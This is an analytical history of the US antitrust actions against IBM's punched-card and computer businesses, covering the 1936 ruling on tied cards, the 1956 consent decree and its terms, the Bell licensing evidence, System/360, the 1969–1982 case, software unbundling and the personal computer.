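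The agreement may have gone further. Woolsey's final decree of December 1935 in *United States vs. International Business Machines Corporation, et al* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York) barred IBM from making agreements with competitors on a longer list of subjects, including refusing to sell machines, fixing rents, and charging more for repairs when a customer used outside cards. The list is only a hint of what the agreement covered, since a decree can forbid things that the parties never did. IBM and Remington cancelled the agreement after the government sued, and did not contest this part of the case.

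Remington gave up a large potential market. Even in 1935, 28 per cent of IBM's cards were the 45-column kind that Remington could make. That was about 840 million cards a year, more than Remington's entire output. If IBM's three billion cards were 81 per cent of the total, the total was 3.7 billion, and Remington's 19 per cent was about 700 million. Stone's opinion gives approximately 600 million, which does not fit the shares he uses, though the difference does not affect his ruling. He may have taken 19 per cent of IBM's three billion, which is 570 million, instead of 19 per cent of the total.

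In return, IBM agreed not to sell cards to Remington's customers. Remington had less to lose than IBM from open competition in cards because it had far fewer customers, so it is not clear why it accepted these terms. Woolsey took the agreement as evidence that the two companies would otherwise have competed, since they had no other reason to promise not to.

The agreement was barely a year old when the government sued in March 1932. The agreement protected IBM's income from cards, but it came too late to explain IBM's large lead in machines.

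### Why IBM was so far ahead of Remington Rand

IBM sold a service along with its machines. Its salesmen worked out which figures a customer needed and where each should go on the card, and the price of the cards included this work. IBM ran a school to train the salesmen, at great expense according to the agreed facts. Their help could matter as much as the machine to an office with one tabulating machine and nobody who knew how to plan a card.

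IBM also served customers too small to rent machines. Jordan cites a 1934 estimate that an office needed about 1,500 operations a day to justify having its own equipment. IBM's service bureaus across the country processed cards for a fee, and a business that started with a bureau would already have its records on IBM's cards when it grew large enough to rent.

Remington Rand's tabulating business was weaker in the same areas. Before the 1927 merger, the president of Powers's company told Metropolitan Life that a lack of money limited how much unpaid development work it could do. The merger brought in capital, but Yates finds that tabulating never became central to Remington Rand or received enough attention from its managers. Jordan adds that the Depression began before the new company had finished organizing its combined businesses.

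The timing also suggests that these differences mattered. Jordan estimates that Powers's company made a profit of about $1.8 million in 1925, against $4.5 million for IBM as a whole, which still included clocks and scales. The Powers figure is rough because he gets it by subtracting the other merged firms' profits from the combined total. Even so, Powers's company seems to have been a larger rival in 1925 than its successor was ten years later, with 14 per cent of tabulating machines. IBM was already leasing all its tabulating machines in 1925, but it had not yet brought out a card that Remington's machines could not read, and its only competitor had not yet become a division of a company in financial trouble.

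## What did the 1936 ruling and the 1956 decree change for punched cards?

The government sued IBM twice over its punched-card business. The first case ended in 1936 with an order that let customers use cards from any maker, but in 1952 IBM still had about 90 per cent of tabulating machine sales. The second ended in 1956 with a much longer order. By the end of 1962, other firms had almost half of the country's card-making capacity.

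### The Supreme Court's ruling

IBM had already agreed to cancel its 1931 agreement with Remington Rand, so the courts only had to decide whether its leases could require customers to use its cards. Because the Clayton Act covers conditions that "may" harm competition, the government did not have to prove that harm had already occurred. Stone thought it had, and that the requirement had been "an important and effective step in the creation of monopoly".

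The Act forbids conditions against using a competitor's supplies. IBM's leases did not mention competitors but required customers to use IBM's cards. Stone thought the wording made no difference, because customers had no use for the cards outside the leased machines. He contrasted this with an earlier case in which a distributor, Sinclair, had leased petrol pumps to retailers on condition that they pumped only its petrol. The Court had allowed that condition because the retailers could still buy and sell other companies' petrol. By contrast, an office that rented only IBM machines could not use another maker's cards at all.

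IBM also offered to prove that it held patents on the cards and machines, and argued that the leases gave it no more protection than the patents did. In *Henry v. A. B. Dick* (1912), the Court had let the owner of a patented machine tie unpatented supplies to it. Congress knew of that decision when it passed the Clayton Act two years later, which is one reason the ban covers patented machines too.

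Stone also gave a practical reason for refusing to consider the patents. If a patent excused a tie, the tie could keep competing supplies out without any court testing the patent. To prevent that, courts would have to examine the patent in every tying case, usually without settling whether it was valid, since infringement would not be the issue.

After the 1936 ruling, a new card maker no longer had to worry about its customers' leases, but IBM was still free to sue it for patent infringement. Such a suit looked weak, since Stone read IBM's patents as covering only cards already punched. Defending against it would still have cost money, though, and a small printer might not have wanted the risk.

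IBM could still require cards to meet a specification. But IBM would write the specification and its own staff would maintain the machines, so it could have used trivial faults to reject a competitor's cards.

### What the first decree ordered

The Supreme Court upheld a 1935 decree of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York that declared the card conditions in IBM's existing leases void. The decree gave IBM six months to cancel the conditions and notify every user in writing. It also permanently barred IBM from putting such a condition in a lease or a sale.

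The decree also banned the 15 per cent surcharge that federal agencies had paid to use their own cards, along with any discount with the same effect. If a machine rented for $300 a month, IBM could no longer charge $345 to a customer who used other cards. Without the ban on discounts, it could have raised everyone's rent to $345 and taken $45 off for customers who bought its cards. The same rule covered repairs, so IBM could not offer free service only to buyers of its cards.

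The decree stopped IBM from agreeing with competitors not to sell machines, but IBM could still refuse to sell them on its own. IBM also kept its card presses and did not have to license its patents. The order let customers buy cards from other companies but did little to help those companies make them.

### IBM's position between the two cases

In 1952 IBM was apparently the only American maker of electrical tabulating machines, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum In Support Of Joint Motion* (1996). It had about 90 per cent of sales of electrical and mechanical machines combined. The 1935 figure of 85.7 per cent measured machines in use, so the two are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign that IBM's share had fallen.

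This is some evidence against the idea that tied cards protected IBM's machines from competition. If the tie had been keeping out firms that would start with cards and move on to machines, at least one might have appeared in the 16 years after it ended, but none seems to have. This evidence is limited because other barriers remained, and a firm that could not get a press or a patent licence could not have started making cards.

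It is harder to tell what happened to IBM's share of cards, which was 81 per cent in 1935. The decree should have reduced it, but the available evidence for the next 20 years is indirect. IBM's own figures for the mid-1950s, when cards brought in about 20 per cent of its revenue and 30 per cent of its profit, imply a margin on cards about 1.7 times the margin on everything else:

(30 ÷ 20) ÷ (70 ÷ 80) = 1.71

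IBM would have found it difficult to keep such a margin if other firms had been competing hard for its card customers. Lower costs than its competitors had might also explain the margin, but the government did not think competition had arrived either, and in its second case it accused IBM of holding back other card makers.

### The 1956 decree

The government filed that case on 21 January 1952 under the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation and agreements that restrain trade. Jordan puts the punched-card industry's 1951 sales at more than $440 million. According to IBM's *Business Conduct Guidelines*, a 1975 booklet for its employees, the main charges concerned IBM's refusal to sell machines, its control of patents and know-how, and its treatment of independent card makers, service bureaus and the used-machine market. The government wanted the court to make IBM give up its card and service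 bureau businesses altogether.

IBM denied the charges, and the two sides settled in January 1956 before any witness had testified. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956) contains the full text of their consent decree. Much of it followed a 1953 decree against United Shoe Machinery, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Statement of Issues* (1995). The IBM decree relied mainly on conduct remedies and dealt with most of the barriers that the first decree had left in place.

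The 1956 decree required IBM to sell its machines as well as lease them, at prices with a "commercially reasonable relationship" to the rents. IBM also had to pay its salesmen at least as much for a sale as for a lease. Otherwise, they could have kept the lease-only policy alive in practice by steering customers towards leases. In any lawsuit over these rules between 1958 and 1966, IBM had to prove that it had complied.

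For 18 months, starting no later than January 1957, customers could also buy the machines they were already renting. IBM could charge no more than the price of a new machine, less 10 per cent for each full year of the rented machine's age. Suppose a new sorter cost $3,000 and rented for $55 a month. A customer who had rented one for five years could buy it for at most $1,500, or about 27 months' rent.

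According to a later account by the U.S. Department of Justice, the government's lawyer told the court that the decree was meant above all to create a second-hand market in IBM's machines. IBM could have prevented such a market by buying machines back and scrapping them, so the decree let it take back machines it had sold, but only as trade-ins or as credit against what a customer owed. IBM then had to offer them to second-hand dealers for no more than 85 per cent of the age-reduced price, which comes to $1,275 for the five-year-old sorter. It had to send dealers a list of these machines at least every 30 days and keep each one available for 60 days.

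Owners who could get repairs only from IBM would still have depended on it, so IBM had to sell parts to owners and independent repairers for as long as it kept them for its own leased machines. It also had to supply repair manuals and, for five years, train independent repairers at cost. Customers could alter their machines or attach other equipment, though IBM could object if this made a leased machine much more expensive to maintain.

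For ten years, IBM also had to let customers end the lease on a standard machine after one year, with no more than three months' notice. Its leases seem to have been short already, so this provision may owe more to the United Shoe decree than to IBM's own conduct. Still, it stopped IBM from lengthening its leases in response to the sale requirement.

The patent terms covered every patent IBM owned at the start of 1956 and any it acquired over the next five years. Anyone could apply for a licence. IBM had to license its existing patents on cards and card-making machinery free of charge, and could charge a reasonable royalty on the others. If IBM and the applicant could not agree on a royalty, either could ask the court to set it, and IBM had to justify the amount it wanted. The applicant could start manufacturing in the meantime.

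A patent does not always contain enough information to build a machine, so for five years IBM had to give licensees its working drawings and production methods for cards, card-making machinery and a long list of tabulating machines, charging no more than its costs. The decree also restricted exclusive patent licences and long contracts with outside inventors. These restrictions would have made it harder for IBM to repeat what it did in 1922, when it bought Peirce's patents and hired him, although it could still take on inventors as regular employees.

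New card makers also needed presses and suitable paper. For five years IBM had to sell up to 30 of its rotary presses a year to firms that could not get them in reasonable time from press manufacturers. It also had to sell these firms any card paper it could spare, at cost. IBM was barred from persuading suppliers to refuse these firms, setting unreasonable specifications for cards, or cutting prices only for the customers a new firm was trying to win. It could still match a competitor's price, or charge less where a customer was cheaper to supply.

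The 1956 decree let IBM keep its service bureau business, but only in a separate subsidiary that did not use IBM's name or share its employees. The subsidiary had to get its machines on the same terms as any independent bureau.

As a backstop to its card terms, the decree required IBM to sell, after seven years, any card-making capacity above 50 per cent of the national total. Once four years had passed, IBM could avoid the sale by satisfying the court that "substantial competitive conditions" existed or that the sale was unnecessary. The requirement was much less than the government had asked for, but it gave IBM a reason to let other firms grow, since their growth would reduce the capacity it had to sell.

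### Card making after 1956

According to IBM, it had 51.6 per cent of the national capacity for making cards by 1963. An order of 14 January 1963, which both sides accepted, required IBM to sell the excess by September. Under the order, capacity meant the number of cards each firm's presses could produce per hour. IBM had to offer the surplus presses to other firms for 90 days, at used prices that fell with age as they did for tabulating machines.

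IBM had to sell only about 3 per cent of its own press capacity, or 1.6 points of national capacity, to bring its share down from 51.6 to 50 per cent. If its share was still near the 1935 figure when the decree took effect, it must have fallen a long way before the sale. If IBM had started at 81 per cent in 1956 and added no presses, the other firms would have had to quadruple their capacity to bring its share down to 51.6 per cent.

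The 81 per cent figure is a share of cards made, while the 1963 figure is a share of capacity. If other firms had idle presses in 1963, as they may have, IBM's share of sales would have been larger than its share of capacity. Part of the fall may have come before 1956, but most of it probably came after the second decree. The government had asked in 1952 for the sale of IBM's whole card business, and both sides later agreed to a limit of 50 per cent, so they presumably thought IBM was well above that level.

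The 1963 order also set a separate test for "special feature" cards, such as those with numbering, scoring or printing on the back. The presses IBM sold in 1963 had to be able to make them. If IBM still had more than half the capacity for these cards at the end of 1967, it would have to sell more presses. This suggests that the government thought competition was weaker in these cards than in plain ones. IBM's share was under 50 per cent, so it did not have to make the second sale.

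It is unclear how many firms had entered. The 1963 order required IBM to offer its surplus presses to every firm licensed under its card patents, so the government evidently expected some of them to want more capacity. But the other half of the industry could have been two large firms or twenty small printers. A 50 per cent share for IBM would alone have contributed 50² = 2,500 points to the HHI, so a market that met the decree's target would still count as highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines.

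It is also uncertain whether cards became cheaper. Cards for IBM's machines were close substitutes for one another, and IBM's margin had left room to undercut it, so a lower price was the obvious way for entrants to win customers. But some may have competed on delivery or special printing instead. IBM's loss of capacity share is good evidence that other firms entered the market, but much weaker evidence that prices fell.

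### The decree and the arrival of computers

Computers were replacing tabulating machines by the time IBM signed the decree. Jordan, writing in May 1956, thought punched-card systems had peaked in the late 1940s. According to a 1955 Justice Department memo, Thomas Watson Jr., by then IBM's president, predicted that card-operated accounting machines would be out of use within five years. The government worried that a decree limited to tabulating machines would be "obsolete before it is operative", and the parties agreed to cover computers too.

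The 1956 decree probably came too late to show whether it could have restored competition in tabulating machines. In 1956 IBM shipped 85.2 per cent of new computer systems by value and Remington Rand 9.7 per cent. Their relative shares in tabulating machines were about the same, according to Brock's 1975 study of the computer industry, which the U.S. Department of Justice quotes. So IBM still led Remington by roughly nine to one in tabulating machines after 20 years under the 1936 ruling.

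The new sale terms did not have to start until 1957. A company that obtained IBM's drawings that year would have had to build a factory for a product that customers were beginning to abandon. Second-hand dealers had a better opportunity because they needed no factory, but their machines were also losing value to computers. Any decline in IBM's tabulating business after 1956 is therefore weak evidence of the decree's effect.

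The same explanation works badly for cards. Computers could reduce the number of cards customers bought, but a smaller market would not by itself move half the capacity to other firms. Early computers also used cards, so demand for them did not disappear as soon as an office replaced its tabulating machine. IBM designed its 650, introduced in 1954, to work with ordinary punch-card equipment, and customers could feed it the cards they already had.

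The licences, presses and 50 per cent limit all applied to cards in particular, and they are a more convincing explanation for the change than computers. IBM was making 30 per cent of its profit from cards in the mid-1950s, which is a lot to give up voluntarily. Computers may still have helped new card makers indirectly, because IBM had less reason to fight for the business or buy new presses if it expected cards to become less important.

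It is difficult to say which of these terms mattered most, because they took effect together. The first decree offers a partial comparison, since ending the tie apparently did not bring substantial entry in 20 years. Substantial entry followed within seven years when the tie was ended and patents, presses and paper were also opened up. But the threat of a forced sale could have produced the same result by persuading IBM not to expand.

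### Compulsory licensing at Bell

The best measurement of the effect of compulsory licensing alone comes from the Bell System, which settled its own antitrust case in 1956. Bell owned or controlled 98 per cent of long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. The government had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, the parent company, and to split Western Electric into three. After the Department of Defense lobbied for Bell, the company stayed whole, but it had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of industries other than telecommunications.

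Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the Bell case to isolate the effect of licensing, which authorities usually combine with structural remedies. The decree opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired US patents. The economists measured follow-on innovation by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's, and compared these counts with citations to similar patents that the decree did not cover.

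The decree increased citations to Bell's patents by 17 per cent, or about 1,000, in the first five years. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for large, old companies. This fits the view that small firms have more trouble negotiating licences with a dominant patent owner.

The timing also supports the finding. Citations to the two groups of patents followed the same trend until 1956, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021). They then diverged, before converging again by about 1961, roughly when the Bell patents expired.

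But Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in telecommunications, the market the government had sued over. Bell's operating companies, the main buyers of telephone equipment, kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by other firms. A free patent licence was of little use to a company that could not sell the resulting telephone. The later journal version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), again found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

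Some of that increase may have come from the other half of the decree. Knowing that Bell could not enter its business might have encouraged a transistor start-up as much as the free licence did. Bell had not been active in those industries before, so the effect of keeping it out may have been small, but the study cannot entirely separate it from the effect of free licensing. The size of the increase also seems to depend on the technology. Watzinger and colleagues contrast their result with Galasso and Schankerman's finding of a 50 per cent increase after courts invalidated patents, and with Sampat and Williams's finding of no effect for gene patents.

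Card making had more in common with the industries outside telecommunications. IBM's customers were thousands of separate businesses, and since 1936 they had been free to buy cards from anyone. A printer with a licence and a press could sell to them. The Bell evidence therefore makes it more plausible that free licences helped card makers, although that evidence is about new inventions, and a card maker could enter the market without inventing anything.

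Tabulating machines fall between Bell's two kinds of market. Unlike AT&T, which owned the telephone companies, IBM did not own its customers, so another manufacturer could at least try to sell to them. But those customers had files on IBM's cards and relied on its salesmen and repair staff, and a patent licence would not have removed those advantages. IBM could also charge applicants royalties on its machine patents and ask for a licence to their patents in return.

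The harm to the patent owner's own research may have differed too. After Bell's decree, its patents built on its earlier ones less often, but the drop was smaller than the increase at other companies. Watzinger and colleagues think the drop was probably limited because Bell was a monopoly whose rate of return the government regulated. The government didn't regulate IBM's rate of return, so free licensing of all its inventions might have discouraged IBM more. IBM's decree reduced that risk by allowing royalties on most of its patents and excluding any it acquired after 1960.

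## How did IBM come to dominate computers, and what ended that dominance?

Remington Rand, IBM's much smaller rival in punched cards, led the computer market at the start of the 1950s. It had bought two early American computer companies and sold a machine called the Univac. By 1955 IBM had more computers installed than Remington Rand, and in 1969 the government put IBM's share of revenue from general-purpose computers at about 70 per cent. IBM still sold most of the largest machines in the 1990s, but by then customers were doing much of their computing on smaller ones.

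### How IBM overtook Univac

In the spring of 1954 IBM and Univac were "running a close horse race", according to a memoir by Thomas Watson Jr. quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Preliminary Statement of Issues* (1995). By the 1956 presidential election, by Watson's count, IBM had 87 computers in operation and 190 on order, while all other makers combined had 41 in operation and 40 on order.

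Watson seems to have counted only large machines. A January 1956 letter to the Justice Department listed 1,117 IBM computers installed or on order, against 31 for its main competitor. Most of the difference was probably the IBM 650, a medium-sized computer that rented for about $4,000 a month and worked with a customer's existing card equipment. IBM had 77 per cent of the machines in Watson's count, but 97 per cent of the two companies' combined total in the letter. The letter was part of a complaint about IBM, so its figures may be less reliable, but they suggest IBM's lead was largest in the computer most closely connected to punched cards.

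IBM's punched-card customers are a good explanation for its success, but they gave it an advantage only once it had a computer that suited them. Their records and procedures already suited the 650, and Remington Rand had far fewer punched-card customers to move to computers. IBM had the same customers in the early 1950s, when Univac was ahead.

*Historical Narrative The 1950s* (Mancke, Fisher and McKie, 1980) instead credits IBM's management and customer support. IBM's staff planned applications with customers, trained their employees and helped with programming. By this account, Remington Rand marketed its computers poorly, lost key employees and never settled a feud between its computer groups in Philadelphia and Minnesota. The three economists wrote for IBM's defence in an antitrust case, so they had reason to attribute its success to good management rather than inherited market power.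 But some of their evidence comes from competitors, such as Ray Macdonald of Burroughs, who testified that IBM was "extremely well managed". The two explanations also overlap, because a salesman who had planned a customer's card system already knew what the customer's computer would have to do.

IBM's rental income helped pay for its computers, and short leases let nervous customers try one without buying it. Reason's *IBM* (1974) puts the company's income at $460 million by 1954. But Richard Bloch, who ran Raytheon's computer division until 1955, testified that IBM's resources had once been no greater than those of Sperry Rand (Remington Rand's successor) or General Electric. He thought IBM organised its resources better and was more committed to computers. Rental income may explain how IBM could afford to enter the business, but it only weakly explains why IBM beat companies of similar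 size.

Military contracts probably helped IBM most with its large computers. IBM built the computers for SAGE, an air-defence system that combined reports from radar stations. The work gave its engineers experience with magnetic-core memory, which IBM also used in its large commercial computers. SAGE had less to do with the 650, the machine that gave IBM its widest lead, because the 650 stored its data on a rotating magnetic drum. Remington Rand also had military customers, since the Pentagon was running one of its Univacs by 1952.

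Discounts to universities came too late to explain why IBM overtook Univac. In October 1955 IBM offered 60 per cent off the rent of its 650 computer to institutions that taught both scientific computing and data processing. The discount may have helped IBM stay ahead, since many students learned to program on its machines.

### The 1956 decree creates a competitor in leasing

IBM had begun leasing computers without selling them, as it had done with tabulating machines. It first tried to keep computers out of the 1956 decree, then tried to limit the terms that applied to them. The decree required IBM to license its computer patents, but it had to share manufacturing drawings only for tabulating machines.

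The requirement to sell computers created a used-machine market and, though nobody had planned it, companies that bought IBM computers and leased them out in competition with IBM.

In an invented example, IBM sells a computer for $480,000 or rents it for $12,000 a month. A leasing company buys one and rents it out for $10,000 a month. Ignoring interest, it recovers the price in 48 months and makes a profit if customers keep the machine longer. The customer saves $2,000 a month and still has an IBM computer. IBM could have discouraged this business by raising the sale price, but the decree tied sale prices to rents. The main danger to the leasing company was that IBM would release a much better computer in the third year, which would reduce the rent the company could charge for the old one.

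Leasing companies made it harder for IBM to raise its rents but did not reduce its share of the machines customers used. Brock's study of the industry puts IBM's share of computers by value at 75.3 per cent in 1956, close to the government's later estimate of about 70 per cent of revenue. The two figures measure different things, but they give little sign that the decree helped other manufacturers win customers from IBM.

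The market for used IBM machines was still active in the 1990s, when the U.S. Department of Justice reviewed the decree. The department found that used mainframes, the industry's name for its largest computers, were among the closest substitutes for new IBM ones. It also interviewed 14 leasing and financing companies, more than any other kind of IBM competitor.

### The service bureau rule

The service bureau terms are the part of the 1956 decree most like a rule for cloud providers. In the 1960s some bureaus began to offer time-sharing, which let many customers use one computer at once, usually over telephone lines.

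IBM made the machines that independent bureaus needed and also ran a bureau that competed with them. It could have charged them more than it charged its own bureau, or delivered new models to its own bureau first. To prevent this, the decree required IBM to run its bureau as a separate subsidiary and to offer independent bureaus the same terms. A chip maker that rents out computing capacity in competition with its own cloud customers has a similar conflict of interest.

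It is hard to tell how well the rule worked. The separation may have helped independent bureaus in its first 17 years, but fast-growing demand for computing also helped the bureaus that succeeded in that period. IBM sold the subsidiary to Control Data, a computer maker, when it settled that company's lawsuit in 1973. The rule still applied to any bureau business that IBM ran afterwards, and the Justice Department investigated that business in 1993 and 1994 without finding a violation. A court ended the rule in January 1996.

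### System/360 and its imitators

At the start of the 1960s IBM sold more than 15 processors in at least seven lines, according to Mancke, Fisher and McKie's *Historical Narrative The 1960s* (1980). A customer who outgrew one machine had great difficulty moving its work to another, even within the same line. This gave competitors an opening, because moving to a larger IBM computer could be almost as much trouble as switching to a competitor's.

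In 1961 IBM cancelled a new series of computers on which it had spent many millions of dollars. In April 1964 it announced System/360, a family of small and large machines with a common design, so a customer could move to a bigger model and keep its programs. IBM kept later generations compatible, which gave customers less and less reason to start again with another maker. Programs now kept customers with IBM much as files of 80-column cards once had. By the mid-1990s IBM estimated that customers had more than a trillion lines of specially written code for System/360 and its successors.

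The common design also helped competitors, who could now make one product that worked with many IBM computers. Companies such as Telex and Memorex sold equipment that plugged into IBM's computers in place of IBM's own equipment. In 1975 Amdahl introduced a whole mainframe that ran IBM's operating system, the software that controls a computer and runs its other programs, so customers could switch from an IBM computer to Amdahl's and keep their programs.

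But these makers depended on technical information from IBM. To build a disk drive for a new IBM computer, a company had to know the interface, meaning how the two would exchange signals. Suppose a competitor needs a year to design the drive, and IBM's own version will sell for four years. If IBM publishes the interface only when it ships the computer, the competitor misses the first of those four years. If IBM then changes the interface, the competitor has to pay to redesign its drive.

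The 1956 decree required IBM to supply manuals to its customers, including makers of compatible equipment, but only once a computer had shipped. The European Commission later alleged that IBM was abusing a dominant position by withholding interface information until shipment. IBM settled in 1984 by agreeing to disclose the information earlier under specified conditions, and it withdrew from the agreement in 1995.

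In 1994 Amdahl and Hitachi, which made IBM-compatible mainframes, together had 25 per cent of shipments of systems costing more than $1 million, against IBM's 65 per cent. Amdahl had entered the market nine years before the undertaking, so the undertaking did not start this competition, though it may have helped it survive. Even with earlier disclosure, both companies needed IBM's operating system, and the Justice Department thought this dependence would keep them behind IBM and limit their growth.

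### The case of 1969 to 1982

In January 1969 the government sued IBM again, accusing it of monopolising the market for general-purpose computers through its conduct between 1961 and 1969. It wanted the court to break the company up. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995) sorts the charges into several groups.

One charge concerned IBM's bundling of software and support into the price of a computer, which left independent software companies competing with something customers had already paid for. The government also accused IBM of selling "fighting machines", computers on which it expected unusually low profits, to keep customers from buying a competitor's product. Other charges covered the discounts to universities, tactics against leasing companies, and changes to interfaces that made competing equipment incompatible.

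IBM had also allegedly announced computers before it could expect to deliver them on time. A customer who believed a much faster IBM machine was coming might put off buying one from a competitor. *IBM-CDC Antitrust Drama*, a self-published study by michalbrennek, describes a private suit of December 1968 in which Control Data, which specialised in very fast computers, made the same complaint. Control Data built a large database of IBM's alleged misconduct and at first shared its work with the government. When Control Data settled in 1973, it gave the database to IBM, which destroyed it, making the government's case harder to prepare.

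The trial began in 1975 and lasted six years. The government's presentation filled 104,000 pages of transcript, and IBM called 856 witnesses, according to Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020). In January 1982, the government dropped the case before the judge ruled. William Baxter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, called the evidence of unlawful practices "very, very weak" and said IBM had obtained its market share legally.

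Baxter said IBM's market share was still very substantial and that whether it had a monopoly was debatable. IBM asked him to end the 1956 decree because of the dismissal, and he refused. The dismissal is therefore evidence that the government could not prove IBM had broken the law, but little evidence of how much competition IBM faced.

### Why the Justice Department let the decree end

In June 1994, IBM asked the court to end the 1956 decree. The Justice Department at first resisted, arguing that a customer with hundreds of programs written for IBM's mainframes could not easily move them. In January 1996, it agreed to end the terms for personal computers and workstations, and six months later it accepted a gradual phase-out of the rest. The last terms expired on 2 July 2001.

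The department reached this decision after interviewing 93 customers and about 30 competitors. Its main reason was growing competition from other kinds of computer. Most mainframe customers were moving some programs to smaller machines or buying smaller machines for new work. IBM therefore had to compete for that business even if the same customers could not move their older programs. The department also expected IBM not to overcharge customers who could not switch, because a reputation for doing so would drive others away.

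Falling costs had made smaller computers practical for many jobs that had once required a mainframe. In 1972 a mainframe cost $1.3 million for every million instructions it could carry out per second. By 1996 this had fallen below $50,000, and the cost was falling even faster for smaller computers.

The department also thought the decree no longer controlled IBM very well. IBM could not favour customers who rented over those who bought, but it could charge both groups more for its operating system. It had to sell spare parts to independent repairers at the price its own repair business paid, but it could raise that price for everyone. This would increase the repairers' costs, while IBM's repair business would only be paying another part of IBM. The phase-out gave companies that had built businesses around the decree several years to adjust.

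The figures the department used show how unevenly IBM's position had weakened. They measure the value of shipments in 1994.

| Price of system | IBM's share |
|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | 41% |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 58% |
| Over $1 million | 65% |

For the most expensive systems, the HHI was about 4,600, still more than twice the level at which US agencies now consider a market highly concentrated. IBM also controlled about 80 per cent of the market for mainframes that ran its operating system. Its dominance of mainframes had therefore declined much less than the importance of mainframes.

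### Did the threat of antitrust action make IBM unbundle its software?

Smaller machines made mainframes less important, but they don't explain why IBM failed to control the new markets for software and personal computers. IBM had made a similar transition in the 1950s, from punched cards to computers. Wu argues that the antitrust case restrained IBM and so made room for independent companies.

Other economists give competition more of the credit. Franklin Fisher, John McGowan and Joen Greenwood, who had worked on IBM's defence, argued in their 1983 book *Folded, Spindled, and Mutilated* that IBM had succeeded in a competitive market and never had monopoly power. Robert Crandall and Charles Jackson, whom Wu quotes, wrote in 2011 that the case probably contributed little to the changes in the industry. Wu replies that they mention unbundling as one of the government's aims but don't mention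 that IBM then unbundled.

The dates help to test Wu's argument. On 6 December 1968 IBM announced that it expected to change how it charged for computers and support, and it published the details on 23 June 1969. Customers would pay separately for training, for help from IBM's engineers and for new application programs, 17 of which were available at first. Older programs stayed free, and IBM still included the operating system with the computer. IBM made the first announcement before the government sued, so the suit itself cannot have prompted it. But the government had been investigating for a long time, and IBM could see that a suit was likely.

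Watson Jr. later wrote that IBM's general counsel, Burke Marshall, considered bundling a "glaring violation of antitrust law" and expected to lose if IBM had to defend it. In a 2013 Computer History Museum oral history, a participant named Williams agrees that IBM's original motive for unbundling was to ward off antitrust suits. Burton Grad, who worked at IBM, recalls that this was public knowledge and that Watson said so when he announced the task force in December 1968.

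At the trial, however, Watson had described unbundling as a business decision. Mancke and colleagues make the case for that view in their narrative of the 1960s. System/360 had left customers needing much more help, and IBM was paying for it. Experienced customers such as Boeing and Lockheed disliked paying for help they thought they could provide better themselves. Independent companies had also shown that customers would pay for software, so IBM could expect to make money from it.

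Watson's testimony deserves less weight than his memoir on why IBM unbundled. Telling the court that IBM had done so because its lawyer thought bundling was illegal would have damaged the company's defence. He no longer had that reason to shade his account when the memoir was published in 1990, eight years after the case ended. He was, however, recalling events from two decades earlier.

If rising support costs had made bundling unprofitable, IBM's competitors should have given it up too. Honeywell and Univac kept bundling, hoping to attract customers who disliked IBM's new prices, and Univac reported more orders as a result. An RCA executive thought bundling brought in more money. NCR announced separate charges for some software and support in October 1969, then dropped part of the plan three months later. Companies that did not expect a government suit mostly saw bundling as good business.

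But IBM had one cost that they largely did not. Leasing companies kept moving IBM computers to new customers, who then needed help setting them up. Under the 1956 decree, IBM had to give buyers the same free services, other than maintenance, that it gave renters. So as long as IBM supported its own renters for free, it was also helping to support the customers of leasing companies that competed with it. IBM mentioned this problem in its December announcement. If the problem was important, the decree contributed to unbundling in a way that neither side of the dispute emphasises.

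The savings look modest, however. When IBM unbundled, it cut its prices by 3 per cent, which it said was its best estimate of the costs its prices no longer had to cover. IBM may have kept some of the savings, but the figure makes it less likely that support costs alone forced the change. Fear of a lawsuit seems to have been the main reason for unbundling in 1968, with rising costs making the decision easier.

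It is less clear whether unbundling created the software industry. Independent software companies existed before 1969, though Wu describes the business as small. Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) argues that IBM would probably have unbundled without the case, because computer companies have repeatedly combined and separated their products. Wu concedes that software might have become a separate product anyway but argues that the case at least sped up the change. The other makers' reluctance to unbundle suggests that IBM might otherwise have waited several years longer. Packaged software brought in $5.9 billion in the United States in 1987, but by then System/360's common design and the arrival of smaller computers had also created many more customers.

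### IBM and the personal computer

Antitrust pressure is a less convincing explanation for what happened in personal computers. IBM decided to enter that market in earnest in 1980, during the trial, and had a product ready within a year. The computer used an Intel processor and an operating system from Microsoft, then a small company. Microsoft kept the right to sell the operating system to other manufacturers. Compaq and others reproduced the one important part that belonged to IBM, a small program that connected the operating system to the hardware, and sold cheaper computers that ran the same software.

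IBM chose outside parts mainly to save time. Bill Lowe, the first head of the project, said that IBM normally needed four years and 300 people to do anything. Wu accepts this but points out that an exclusive licence would have taken no longer to sign. He cites Joseph Porac, who studied the Microsoft deal and thought IBM was partly trying to avoid accusations that it dominated personal computers. Porac adds that IBM had had bad experiences managing operating systems and did not want to take on another.

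According to Wu's own account, IBM offered to buy CP/M, a competing operating system, outright. That fits poorly with the antitrust explanation, since a company too worried about antitrust law to own the software for its personal computer would not have made the offer. The worry may still have affected what IBM asked of Microsoft, but IBM evidently had no firm rule against owning the software.

In 1986 Bill Gates offered IBM 10 per cent of Microsoft, and IBM declined. Lowe said IBM did not want people to think it dominated the personal computer market too thoroughly. His explanation is more direct evidence of antitrust concern than the original licence is. But the government had dropped its case four years earlier, so IBM would have been worried about a new one.

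Critics of Wu's account can point to differences between the two markets. Truth on the Market notes that makers of personal computers sold to small businesses and consumers, whereas IBM's organisation suited governments and large companies. Many personal computer buyers were also first-time buyers with no IBM files or programs to keep, unlike the punched-card customers who moved to the 650. Yet IBM's model soon became the best-selling personal computer up to that time, so IBM could reach these buyers. It lost control because competitors could sell them nearly the same machine. It is still unclear whether IBM would have insisted on an exclusive licence if it had not been on trial.

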